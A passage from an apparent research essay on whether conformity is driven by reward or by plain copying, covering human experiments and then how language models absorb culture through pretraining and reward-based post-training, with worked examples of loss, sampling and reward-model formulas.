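These experiments provide good evidence that the influence of a partner's choice can last beyond the player's next choice, but they don't show that copying feels rewarding. Najar and colleagues point out that in a task with single-step choices, they cannot distinguish a bonus reward from a higher value or from a lasting tendency to pick the symbol. Players also had to select the partner's symbol themselves before moving on, so some of the lasting effect could come from making that selection. They also knew that each symbol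 was worth the same to them and their partner, so the partner's choice was evidence about which symbol would earn more money.

### After the expert leaves

A simulation by Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, shows that influence can also last without value shaping. Learners searched for rewards of different sizes on a ten-by-ten grid with walls. For the first ten rounds they searched alongside an expert that had already practised on the same grid, and for the last ten they searched alone.

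Some learners used decision biasing, which here meant they tended to move towards the expert's last position. Others used value shaping, which added a bonus to any move they saw the expert make. Half of each kind also had a world model, which recorded where each move led and let them rehearse moves between steps. A third group learned without the expert.

With the expert present, all the social learners outperformed the solitary ones, and those with value shaping did as well as the expert. After the expert left, the value-shaping learners held steady, with or without a world model. Learners with decision biasing and no world model got much worse, falling below solitary learners that also lacked a world model. They had followed the expert along a few paths and knew little about the rest of the grid. Learners with both decision biasing and a world model kept improving and eventually outperformed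 those with value shaping.

So a bias toward following the expert can have a lasting effect even if it stops when the expert leaves, because the learner has been led to places where it found rewards and learned its way around. The learners' world models came to resemble the expert's, although no learner tried to work out what the expert knew. Similarly, a newcomer who follows colleagues to lunch for a week may keep going to the same canteen because they now know the way and like the food.

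When the researchers swapped two of the rewards after the expert left, the bonuses from value shaping led some learners to the wrong places, and their scores dropped at first. All the learners with world models recovered. The simulation included no learner that inferred the expert's goals. Keßler and colleagues say that experiments with people still have to test its predictions.

### Disagreement in the brain scanner

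The idea that agreement is rewarding became influential largely because of brain imaging. In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) scanned people as they rated women's faces. The review *The neuroscience of social conformity* explains that participants then saw what they believed were other people's combined ratings and later rated the faces again. Their second ratings moved towards the group's.

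When a participant's rating differed from the group's, activity rose in a part of the medial frontal cortex that responds to conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum associated with expecting rewards. The larger these responses were, the more people changed their ratings afterwards. Klucharev and colleagues compared the pattern to the error signal in reward learning when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Surprise alone should not produce this drop in striatal activity. A 2016 meta-analysis by Wu, Luo and Feng also found that, across studies, activity in the ventral striatum was lower the further people were from the group.

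*How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues, 2010) found a similar result with music. In scans of 28 adults, agreeing with two expert reviewers about a piece of music activated a region of the ventral striatum that also responded when people received a token for music they valued.

It is risky to conclude from this that agreement is a reward, because different processes can use the same brain region. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, point out that the ventral striatum also responds to novel and unpleasant events, and that its activity increases when people imitate simple body movements. They add that Levorsen and colleagues (2021) looked for a brain signal common to social and ordinary rewards and did not find one.

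Even a true reward error could have more than one cause. Someone who learns that everyone else found a face less attractive may feel left out, or may conclude that they misjudged it. *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority* argues that the error mechanism seems to be involved whether people conform to be accurate or to win approval. If so, detecting the mechanism doesn't show which motive people had.

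Changing brain activity gives stronger evidence than recording it. Klucharev's group later used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the medial frontal cortex, and people then conformed less than after a sham treatment. That suggests the region contributes to conformity but does not show that agreement is pleasant. Drugs that alter dopamine would have the same limitation, because a drug that made people conform less might have weakened the pleasure of agreeing, reduced their attention to the group, or slowed all their learning. The dopamine results in young finches were hard to interpret for the same reason.

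### Giving up money to agree

Behavioural experiments can test the reward explanation more directly, because people will give something up to get what they find rewarding. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, taught 30 students how often each of six slots on a game board paid an imaginary dollar. The students then chose between pairs of slots after seeing what six previous players had supposedly picked.

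The students chose the worse slot more often when most previous players had picked it. When the two slots were equally good, they sided with the majority 66% of the time. A model that included a reward for agreement fitted the choices better than one that included only money. In that model, agreeing with everyone was worth about 39 imaginary cents on average. The students hardly needed the others' advice, because nearly all their estimates of the odds were accurate when the researchers tested them at the end. But the money was imaginary, so they gave up little by agreeing.

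In a second experiment, another 30 students watched named players who always sided with the majority or always went against it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the conforming players between 6 and 7 for likability and the dissenters just under 4. The players' winnings did not reliably affect these ratings. The students later chose between unfamiliar slots, and 69% of the time they took the one a conformist had endorsed over the one a dissenter had endorsed.

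Mistry and Liljeholm interpret this as the value of agreement transferring to the people associated with it. They suggest that people may have learned to like agreement because groups often judge better than individuals, and agreeing with them has often led to good results. A simpler explanation for the 69% is that the students may have thought someone who goes along with the majority is a safer guide to unfamiliar slots.

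### Colours that appear with agreement

Liljeholm's laboratory later ran a stricter test and reached a different conclusion. If agreeing with others triggers a general reward signal, other things present at that moment should also become more attractive, whereas they should not if people merely copy. A café, for example, can become more appealing to someone who received good news there.

Mauter and Liljeholm had 359 people play online in groups of three for real money. In each round, all three chose between the same two shapes without seeing the others' choices. The screen then showed each player's choice, followed by each shape's payoff. Both shapes in a round drew their payoffs from the same distribution, so the others' choices contained no useful information. The shapes' background colour also changed depending on the result. One colour might always appear when a player had won and the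 other two had agreed, and another when the player had won and the other two had disagreed.

People conformed. After a losing choice, they were slightly more likely to stay with the same shape if both of the others had also picked it. But they did not prefer the colours that had appeared with agreement to those that had appeared with disagreement. In the first study, people who had played for themselves came to like colours that appeared with winning more than colours that appeared with losing, but agreement did not affect their ratings.

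The researchers also compared two models of the players' choices. In the first, agreement counted as extra reward. In the second, only money was rewarding, and players separately learned to repeat what others did. The second model fitted better in both studies, and adding a social reward to it did not improve the fit. The result was much the same for a group that played for charity, where the researchers had expected social pressure to make agreement more rewarding.

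This is the most direct evidence in these experiments against the claim that people conform because agreement feels good. It is compatible with Najar and colleagues' results, because another person's choice can raise a symbol's value without giving the learner pleasure that spreads to the symbol's surroundings.

However, the colour test was not very sensitive. In the second study, people preferred winning colours to losing ones only when the others had disagreed with them, and the charity group's colour ratings were related to neither money nor agreement. If payoffs of a few dollars had so little effect on the ratings, the test could easily have missed the smaller pleasure of agreeing with two strangers. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest that players may enjoy being right, and that being right feels less special when everyone else is too.

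The contrast with the 2019 experiments may also come from how much people could learn from agreement. The students in 2019 saw the majority's choice first and weren't told their winnings while they played, so agreement could still reassure them. In 2026, players found out a moment later whether they had won. That difference fits the idea that agreement is attractive mainly as a sign of being right, but the studies also differed in the money involved, the number of other players and the use of deception.

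This result is fairly compatible with Byrnes's theory, because Approval Reward concerns being thought well of by people one likes or admires. The players were strangers who never saw each other's faces, and two people can pick the same shape without forming an opinion of each other. The result is stronger evidence against a simpler theory on which fitting in with any group feels good.

### Wanting the symbol or the money

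Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks whether watching others can give people new ends, which he defines as things they want for their own sake, or only new means. Najar and colleagues' players may have come to value a symbol in itself after seeing a partner choose it, or concluded that it was more likely to pay. Rigoli thinks the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the symbols always led to money.

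Work on rats suggests how to test whether people value following others for itself or only for the reward it predicts. Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a light before giving them sugar water, and then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to turn on the light. They apparently wanted the light itself, since they no longer wanted the sugar water. With people, an experimenter could announce that the money had run out and see whether participants still preferred the symbol their partner had chosen.

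Rigoli considers a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek the best evidence for new ends. At first, children aged three to five did not perform better when they received plastic discs for correct answers. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children had done to earn them. Afterwards, receiving discs did improve their performance, although nobody had ever exchanged a disc for anything else.

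The children seem to have started wanting discs because others were getting them. They worked at a new task to get one, which goes beyond copying an action. Value shaping could explain this, but so could a wish to have what the others had, or a reasonable guess that adults don't hand out worthless objects.

Adults' preferences can shift towards another person's too. In a study by Garvert and colleagues that Rigoli discusses, people chose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, first for themselves and then for a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. Rigoli points out that the feedback may have rewarded people for choosing as the partner would, so ordinary reward learning could explain the change.

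### What reward models leave out

Psychologists such as Vélez and Gweon have criticised reward models of social learning for leaving out reasoning about other minds. The guest with the bad back shows the problem, because a learner that only adds to stored values cannot take back what it added.

Najar and colleagues accept that people can infer others' preferences, but suggest that people do so mainly when they need to. In many studies that found such inferences, the experimenters had asked participants to predict someone's choices, or had given them no information except other people's choices. In Najar and colleagues' task, players earned points themselves, so they could use a simpler method. This is a reasonable defence of the result, but it limits how far the result applies. The newcomer at the reception, for example, has little experience of their own to rely on, and would do well to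 think about why each guest acts as he does.

The usefulness of such reasoning also depends on how fast the world changes. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, compare an apprentice baker who follows a recipe exactly with one who knows that yeast needs sugar and so can use honey when the sugar runs out. They simulated populations in which some individuals copied actions, some copied goals but incurred a penalty for doing so, and others learned alone. Copying actions did well in stable conditions but became rare when conditions changed often. Copying goals then spread, as long as the penalty was small enough.

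### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence leaves four possibilities open. Agreeing with others may be rewarding from birth, or people may have learned to find it rewarding. People may value agreement only as a sign that they are right. Or they may copy others without any reward for agreeing.

Mauter and Liljeholm's game could distinguish most of these explanations with a few changes. Half the players would learn whether they had won before seeing the others' choices, so they could no longer use agreement as evidence that they were right. If colours paired with agreement became more attractive only to the other half, people would be valuing agreement as information. The experimenters would also pair some colours with winnings of a few cents to measure how small a reward the test can detect. If those colours became more attractive and the colours paired with agreement did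 not, plain copying would be the better explanation.

The players should also meet face to face, and each should have reason to like one of the others and dislike another. If Byrnes is right, agreeing with the liked player should make a colour more attractive, particularly when that player looks pleased, while agreeing with the disliked player should have a weaker effect or even make the colour less attractive. If people only copy, they may still follow the liked player more, but this should not change how attractive they find the colours.

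Testing whether a reward for agreement is innate is harder in adults. Experimenters could add a long phase in which siding with the group usually loses money. A learned liking for agreement should then weaken more than an innate one. But a liking learned over 30 years might also persist through an afternoon of losses, so a clear answer probably depends on the studies of children's everyday rewards that Schultner and colleagues called for.

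## How language models absorb culture from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text and receives no rewards. The culture it has picked up by the end of that stage shows how much predictive learning can absorb from text on its own. Researchers can't run the same test on people because they can't switch off a person's rewards.

### One sentence in training

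Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The guests greeted the host with a bow." A program cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given "The guests greeted the host with a", it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

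Say the model gives "smile" a probability of 30%, "handshake" 25% and "bow" 20%, and spreads the other 25% over everything else. The next token is "bow", so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The training program then works out a correction for each token's score:

correction = learning rate × (1 if the token came next, otherwise 0, minus its probability)

With a learning rate of 0.1, and with everything else treated as a single option, one correction has these effects:

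| Next token | Probability before | Correction to its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| bow | 20% | +0.080 | 21.8% |
| smile | 30% | −0.030 | 29.2% |
| handshake | 25% | −0.025 | 24.5% |
| anything else | 25% | −0.025 | 24.5% |

The loss on the same sentence would now be 1.52.

In real training the program cannot change the scores directly. It works backwards through the formula to find how each parameter affected the scores, then shifts all the parameters slightly, which also changes what the model predicts after similar phrases. It does this at every position in the text, so that the model also learns to predict "host" from "The guests greeted the". The loss for a whole text is the sum

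L = −Σ ln P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given the tokens before it".

A model that only counted which words follow "with a" would do badly here, because almost anything can follow that phrase. To lower its loss, the model has to use information about the guests, the host and any earlier hint about which country they are in. A model trained only to predict words therefore comes to contain information about manners.

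### From prediction to output

To produce text, engineers stop adjusting the parameters and have the model generate one token at a time. Suppose a user types "The newcomer walked up to the host and greeted him with a". The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "bow" has a probability of 60%, the program picks it about six times in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

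A language model's predictions become its behaviour directly, because "bow" is the same token in a training document and in the model's output. Byrnes therefore exempts language models from his argument that imitation needs reward. The exemption covers only text, because a model that describes bows perfectly could not make a robot bow without some further link between words and motors.

Engineers write the sampling program that produces text by drawing tokens from a language model's predictions. This rule for acting on predictions is not part of the training loss. Leibo and colleagues assume that people follow an equivalent rule, doing what they predict someone like them would do. Language models show that a system with such a rule can produce fluent, well-mannered text, but not that human brains contain the rule.

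A pretrained model also has no fixed identity to determine who counts as "someone like me". It continues a sermon as a preacher would and an angry forum post as an angry poster would, so the culture it expresses depends on the text it is given to continue.

### Whose greeting comes out

Suppose 70% of the training passages about meeting a business contact come from places where people shake hands 95% of the time, and 30% come from places where they do so 10% of the time. If the prompt gives no clue about the place, the best prediction for a handshake is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 70%. If mentioning Tokyo in the prompt raises the probability of the second kind of place to 95%, the prediction falls to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 14%.

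The model has learned nothing new between the two prompts. Its default leans towards the customs of whoever wrote most of the text, even though it has also learned the minority's custom. A researcher who asks only the first kind of question will measure the default and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the minority's custom. Writing the prompt in Japanese should work the same way as mentioning Tokyo, since most Japanese text describes Japanese settings. Giving the model a persona should too, as with Cross and colleagues' agents from Kerala, which mostly chose green banners.

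Part of the skew may come from how developers prepare the text. They often strip out the web address, so an article about "the president" no longer shows which country's president it means, and the model has to average over countries. *MAPLE* (2026) kept the web addresses and country labels of news articles during pretraining, then tested the models on questions whose answers depend on the place. Keeping this information gave a modest but consistent benefit, beyond the gain from adding a label to the question. The web address probably accounted for most of the benefit, because it often reveals both the country and the outlet. The study covered only news text, so the result may not carry over to manners or tastes.

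Text is also skewed toward what people thought worth passing on, and labels can't correct this. People rarely write down that everyone bowed as usual, but they do write about the guest who insulted the host. A model therefore learns from a biased sample of what people do.

### A story retold three times

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, looked for this bias in ChatGPT. When people pass a story along a chain, as in the game of telephone, some kinds of detail survive better than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier studies of people and asked it to shorten each one, then to shorten its own summary, for three rounds in all. They ran five chains per experiment and counted how much of each kind of information survived.

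| Information that survived better | Compared with | Estimated advantage in the share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 percentage points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Warnings of danger | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
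| Negative, social and biologically strange details in creation myths | Other details | 8 points |

The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. A man who "takes" an old woman's bag could be helping her, but most of the summaries described him as stealing it.

Psychologists usually attribute these biases in people to evolution, because ancestors who ignored a warning might have died. A language model did not evolve this way, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that it got the biases from its training text, which people had filtered by retelling some things more than others. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, takes the result as a sign that biases found in the laboratory also operate in real culture.

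The model's chains did not match the human ones exactly. In the early steps, people kept more of the details that went against stereotypes and lost them later, while the model favoured stereotypical details from the first summary onward. The model also kept gossip better than other social information, while people kept both equally well. These differences are consistent with the model reproducing the results of human retelling without the attention and memory that produced them.

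The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about prediction alone. OpenAI had already trained this version of ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so the biases may not come only from pretraining. The largest effect also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve bias. The story was a consumer report for a friend who wanted to buy running shoes, so a good summary would keep the warning about sprained ankles and drop the remark about the smell.

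Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected the biases to persist in later models, because developers would see little harm in most of them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions work by Chuang and colleagues on other chains, in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

Models also seem to pick up habits of reasoning from human text. People reason less well when premises are nonsensical or contradict their beliefs, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports a similar pattern in models. The researchers suggest that models may copy reasoning errors in the text people write. They add that people also learn a good deal by imitation, which could explain some human errors too.

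The stories in ChatGPT's chains had no storyteller, so these experiments can't show whether the source of a story matters. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that the source does matter to people. Participants heard a creation story in a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent, and both prestige and content influenced how the story was transmitted.

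### Learning that one source is reliable

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary predictive training can make a model learn more from one source than from another, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and a set of 4,000 famous people, most of whose names they replaced with random codes. Short definitions linked the codes to the names, and each began with one of two meaningless tags, here called A and B.

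In the first stage, definitions with tag A always agreed with the rest of the training text, while definitions with tag B never did. If a tag A definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, xyz was described as a queen in separate documents. A tag B definition might link "abc" to Socrates, while abc was described in other documents as living in the United Kingdom. The two tags covered equal numbers of people.

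In the second stage, the model trained on new, correct definitions, some with each tag. This time no other documents mentioned the new codes, so treating the tags differently could not reduce the loss. The model still answered questions about the new codes better when their definitions had carried tag A. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

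The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new codes and tags. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time. When tag A was right 95% of the time and tag B only 5%, the model absorbed A's wrong definitions more than B's right ones. People can make the same mistake when they rely on a trusted colleague.

One possible mechanism is that learning a definition with tag A shifts the parameters in a direction that also helps with questions about the same code, and that learning one with tag B helps less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these shifts and found this difference, though they aren't sure what causes it. They also replicated the main result in other models, though the effect was noticeable only in those with at least a billion parameters.

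The model may have learned mainly to discount B rather than to favour A. When the researchers asked it directly whom a code stood for, it did even better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with tag A. They could not explain this effect, which disappeared when they combined the two stages.

### Source labels in training text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a related question about memory by training models on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. An eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk about people drawn from a pool so large that each appeared less than once on average.

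The junk cut the amount that models remembered about the repeated people by a factor of up to 20. The researchers then put one special token at the start of every useful biography, without giving the model any indication of what it meant, and the loss of capacity fell to a factor of two. For a model with 100 million parameters, their ratios work out roughly as follows:

| Training text | Repetitions of each useful biography | Useful facts stored |
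|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100 million bits |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 5 million bits |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 33 million bits |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 50 million bits |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 100 million bits |

A model has limited capacity, so a fact that never comes up again is not worth storing. The label lets training adjust the model to store mainly the facts that are likely to recur. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the label to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, and conclude that models could learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But in their experiment, text is useful if its facts are repeated, whether or not they are true, so a label on a website full of popular rumours should work just as well.

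Developers now use labels of this kind in large models. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, began each training text with a readable line giving its type, language, domain and source. At first the model had to predict this line as well as the text. Later the developers counted only errors on the text, assuming the model had learned to use the label. They did this to make learning more efficient and did not measure whether the model learned more from better sources.

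### Whether prediction could produce prestige bias

Tag A had a record of being right, so a learner who relies on it is closer to one who copies successful people, while the label on the biographies marked repetition. The source weighting in these experiments is therefore not prestige bias, which depends on other people's deference.

Text does contain deference, though, since writers quote, cite and paraphrase people they respect. Suppose two authors each write an essay on etiquette, and 500 later documents repeat points from the first essay while five repeat points from the second. Learning the first essay would help a model predict a hundred times as many documents as learning the second. If an author's name is regularly a sign that others will repeat the author's points, training could lead the model to absorb that author's next essay more thoroughly. The model would then give extra weight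 to a source because others follow it, without a reward for admiring anyone.

Neither experiment tested this, and repetition alone might account for most of the effect in the example. A proper test would give two labelled sources equal amounts of text and repetition, and include other documents whose writers defer to only one of them. If the model then absorbed more from that source's new statements, prediction would have produced something close to prestige bias. A source that others defer to is not necessarily truthful, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat widespread conspiracy theories as reliable because so much other text agrees with them.

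Learning to predict a writer is different from imitating that writer. A language model is pretrained to predict despised writers' text as accurately as admired writers' text whenever it appears in the training data. A teenager might stop using a slang word because an unpopular classmate has started using it. Pretraining has no obvious equivalent, unless the text itself records people dropping such words.

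### Frequent text and famous names

A trained model may favour a famous newspaper's claims only because its training text repeated them more often. Both experiments on source weighting control for this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used each tag equally often, and Allen-Zhu and Li compared labelled and unlabelled text with the same number of repetitions. Studies of commercial models usually can't control for repetition, because companies rarely publish their training data.

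Trained models also defer to authorities named in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting facts from different sources favoured governments over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and popular sources over less popular ones. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), eight models changed 39.2% of their recommendations, generally towards higher prestige, when researchers altered only the marks of authority attached to the papers. The prestige of the journal or conference had the largest effect.

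Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models that searched for items on a user's behalf. The models chose between two items, one of which met one fewer requirement than the other. They chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time when it came from a source they favoured and the better one came from a source they disfavoured, but almost never when the sources were swapped.

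Prestige also affects how models judge people and their work. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a model rated identical manuscripts higher when they appeared to come from prestigious universities. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an institution's prestige had about 1.5 times the effect of its country, and that the origin of a person's name had no detectable effect.

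These results don't show that models learned prestige bias from prediction alone, because they come from finished models, which developers have usually also trained with rewards. Song and colleagues found that rewarding a model for picking better items can teach it to use the source as a shortcut. They also found that models fell back on preconceptions about a source when information was missing and relied on them less once the researchers supplied it, much as a sensible shopper would. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models with strong preferences ranked sources in similar orders. Either similar training text or similar reward training could explain that agreement.

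Models don't always use what they have learned about sources, either. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a question whose only answer was in an untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say so when they couldn't answer. Every model answered anyway more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's claim nearly always. Yet the same models could rank the sources correctly when asked, and they did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did better than the rest, and the newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so current models may do better still. A model can evidently contain information about which sources are credible without using it, so how much it defers to a source in its prompt is a poor measure of how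 much it learned from each source in training.

### Cultural technology or intelligent agent

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models to print and libraries, which give people access to what others have written, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know. A price, for example, summarises the decisions of many buyers and sellers. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to think of language models primarily as intelligent agents.

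In their view, people, unlike such technologies, can act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals. Imitation would be pointless if nobody did this, because there would be nothing new to copy. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the article, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues cite as evidence that models make up facts, which they attribute to models having no conception of truth and falsity. They also expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training text and least accurate about rare or new ones, which might make culture more uniform. Finally, they point out that models depend on people at every stage, to write the text, rate answers and supply prompts.

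A language model also needs far more text than a child does. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, note that GPT-3 (2020) trained on over 200 billion tokens, while an average 12-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million, a ratio of about 2,000 to one. They write that predicting the next token is arguably a form of imitation, but that the model lacks the social surroundings in which a child learns. The ratio doesn't show which part of those surroundings explains the gap, because children have sights, sounds and people who answer them as well as rewards that a pretrained model lacks.

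One reply, based on Leibo and colleagues' theory, is that the contrast overrates people. If most human behaviour completes familiar patterns, then a newcomer who bows because the other guests did is also passing on what others have done. Shalizi, one of the article's writers, accepts in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) that much of human culture is formulaic, and he describes generative AI as mechanised tradition. The remaining disagreement is about where new customs come from, which a theory of how people absorb culture doesn't have to explain.

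The argument from made-up facts is also weaker than it looks, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned more from a source whose statements had agreed with other documents. The model could only compare text with other text, but people also accept most of what they know about history or distant countries without checking it. Unlike a model in pretraining, though, people can sometimes check a claim by looking for themselves.

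*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a machine can add something new to human culture. In the experiment, 1,155 people solved puzzles in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. People learned from the previous generation of players, whose scores they could see. In groups made up only of people, one person in 600 discovered the strategy. Another 15 groups included three machine players that had found it, but only in the first generation. In nine of those groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation.

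Those machines learned by trial, error and reward, without any human text, so the result doesn't contradict what Farrell and colleagues claim about language models. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities they attribute only to people, but in March 2025 they judged such systems to be very far off. Developers have since relied much more on reward training, so Farrell and colleagues' description fits a model that has only been pretrained better than it fits the finished systems people now use.

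## What reward training changes in language models, and what the comparison shows about people

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. Part of this is still predictive learning, in which the model learns to predict examples of good answers. The rest uses rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main kinds: rewards for answers that people prefer, and rewards for answers that prove correct, for instance in mathematics or programming.

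### Rewards for answers people prefer

To learn what people prefer, developers show them two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Nobody could judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

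If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier probabilities. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this procedure approximates:

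new probability ∝ old probability × e^(b × score)

where b sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose someone asks a model whether their speech at a reception was any good. With b set to 1, training might have this effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 0 | 42% |
| Tactful | 30% | 1 | 57% |
| Insulting | 10% | −2 | 1% |

The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so the result always depends partly on pretraining. An answer that pretraining left very unlikely needs a very high score to become common.

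### Rewards for correct answers

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess puzzles this way in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. A model received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution, and 0 otherwise.

A reward like this contains little information about what went wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average during this kind of training. A right-or-wrong check gives one verdict on the whole attempt, whereas pretraining on a text of that length would give the model a correction at nearly every token.

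### Where a correct proof comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is post-training. He supports the estimate by imagining a prompt for a difficult proof, and admits that the numbers are a guess.

The gains from different stages of training are easier to compare in bits, where each bit is one doubling of the probability. The gain from a stage is log₂(probability after the stage / probability before it).

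| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| Rewards for preferred answers | 1% | 3 bits |
| Rewards for correct answers | 30% | 5 bits |

Pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95% rather than Byrnes's 99%. This share depends heavily on the starting probability. A model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing any particular ten-token text, and a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ chance for a hundred-token text. Starting from 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ raises pretraining's share to 99.5%, while starting from 10⁻²⁰ lowers it to 87%. A 99% share would require starting from about 10⁻²⁴⁸. A longer proof therefore makes pretraining look more important, even if both kinds of reward training achieve the same as before.

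Most of those 156 bits presumably go into producing text that resembles mathematics. Someone who needs a proof will care more about the last row, where post-training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30%. The example supports Byrnes's claim that models draw mostly on patterns in human text, but it can't show that rewards make little difference to what a model does.

Byrnes also argues that post-training changes a model's parameters much less than pretraining does. He therefore describes post-training as favouring some learned patterns over others, but adds that this may stop being true if developers use far more reward training.

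### The balance in recent models

Developers now use far more reward training than they did two years ago, at least in models with published figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 0.2%. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues' figures give about 0.6% for the ordinary chatbot and 8% for the reasoning version. Both Olmo figures exclude one stage of predictive post-training that the two versions share.

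Some companies report much higher shares. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) claims that post-training the company's programming model took more computation than pretraining the underlying model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says "additional training and RL" took 85% of the computation, but the additional training may include more text prediction. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, so their improvements over 18 months came from post-training.

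These are claims by a vendor and an analyst firm, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that there is little data on how reward training scales. Computation is also a poor measure of how much a model learns. In training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, writing the attempts used 87% of the energy for this part of post-training, and the chips that updated the parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts. This supports Byrnes's point that reward training involves a lot of writing and relatively few updates.

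In February 2026, Byrnes repeated in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. A reader replied that the growing share of reward training should make Byrnes less certain, and that papers from before this growth may not stay relevant for long. The reader has a point, though measuring what reward training adds to a model's behaviour would give a better answer.

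### Old habits and new moves

Researchers disagree about what reward training adds to a language model, as Shen and colleagues describe. Yue and colleagues argue that it mainly strengthens what the model already tends to do, because a pretrained model can match a reward-trained one if both get many tries at each problem. Yuan and colleagues argue that reward training can teach a model to combine old skills into new ones.

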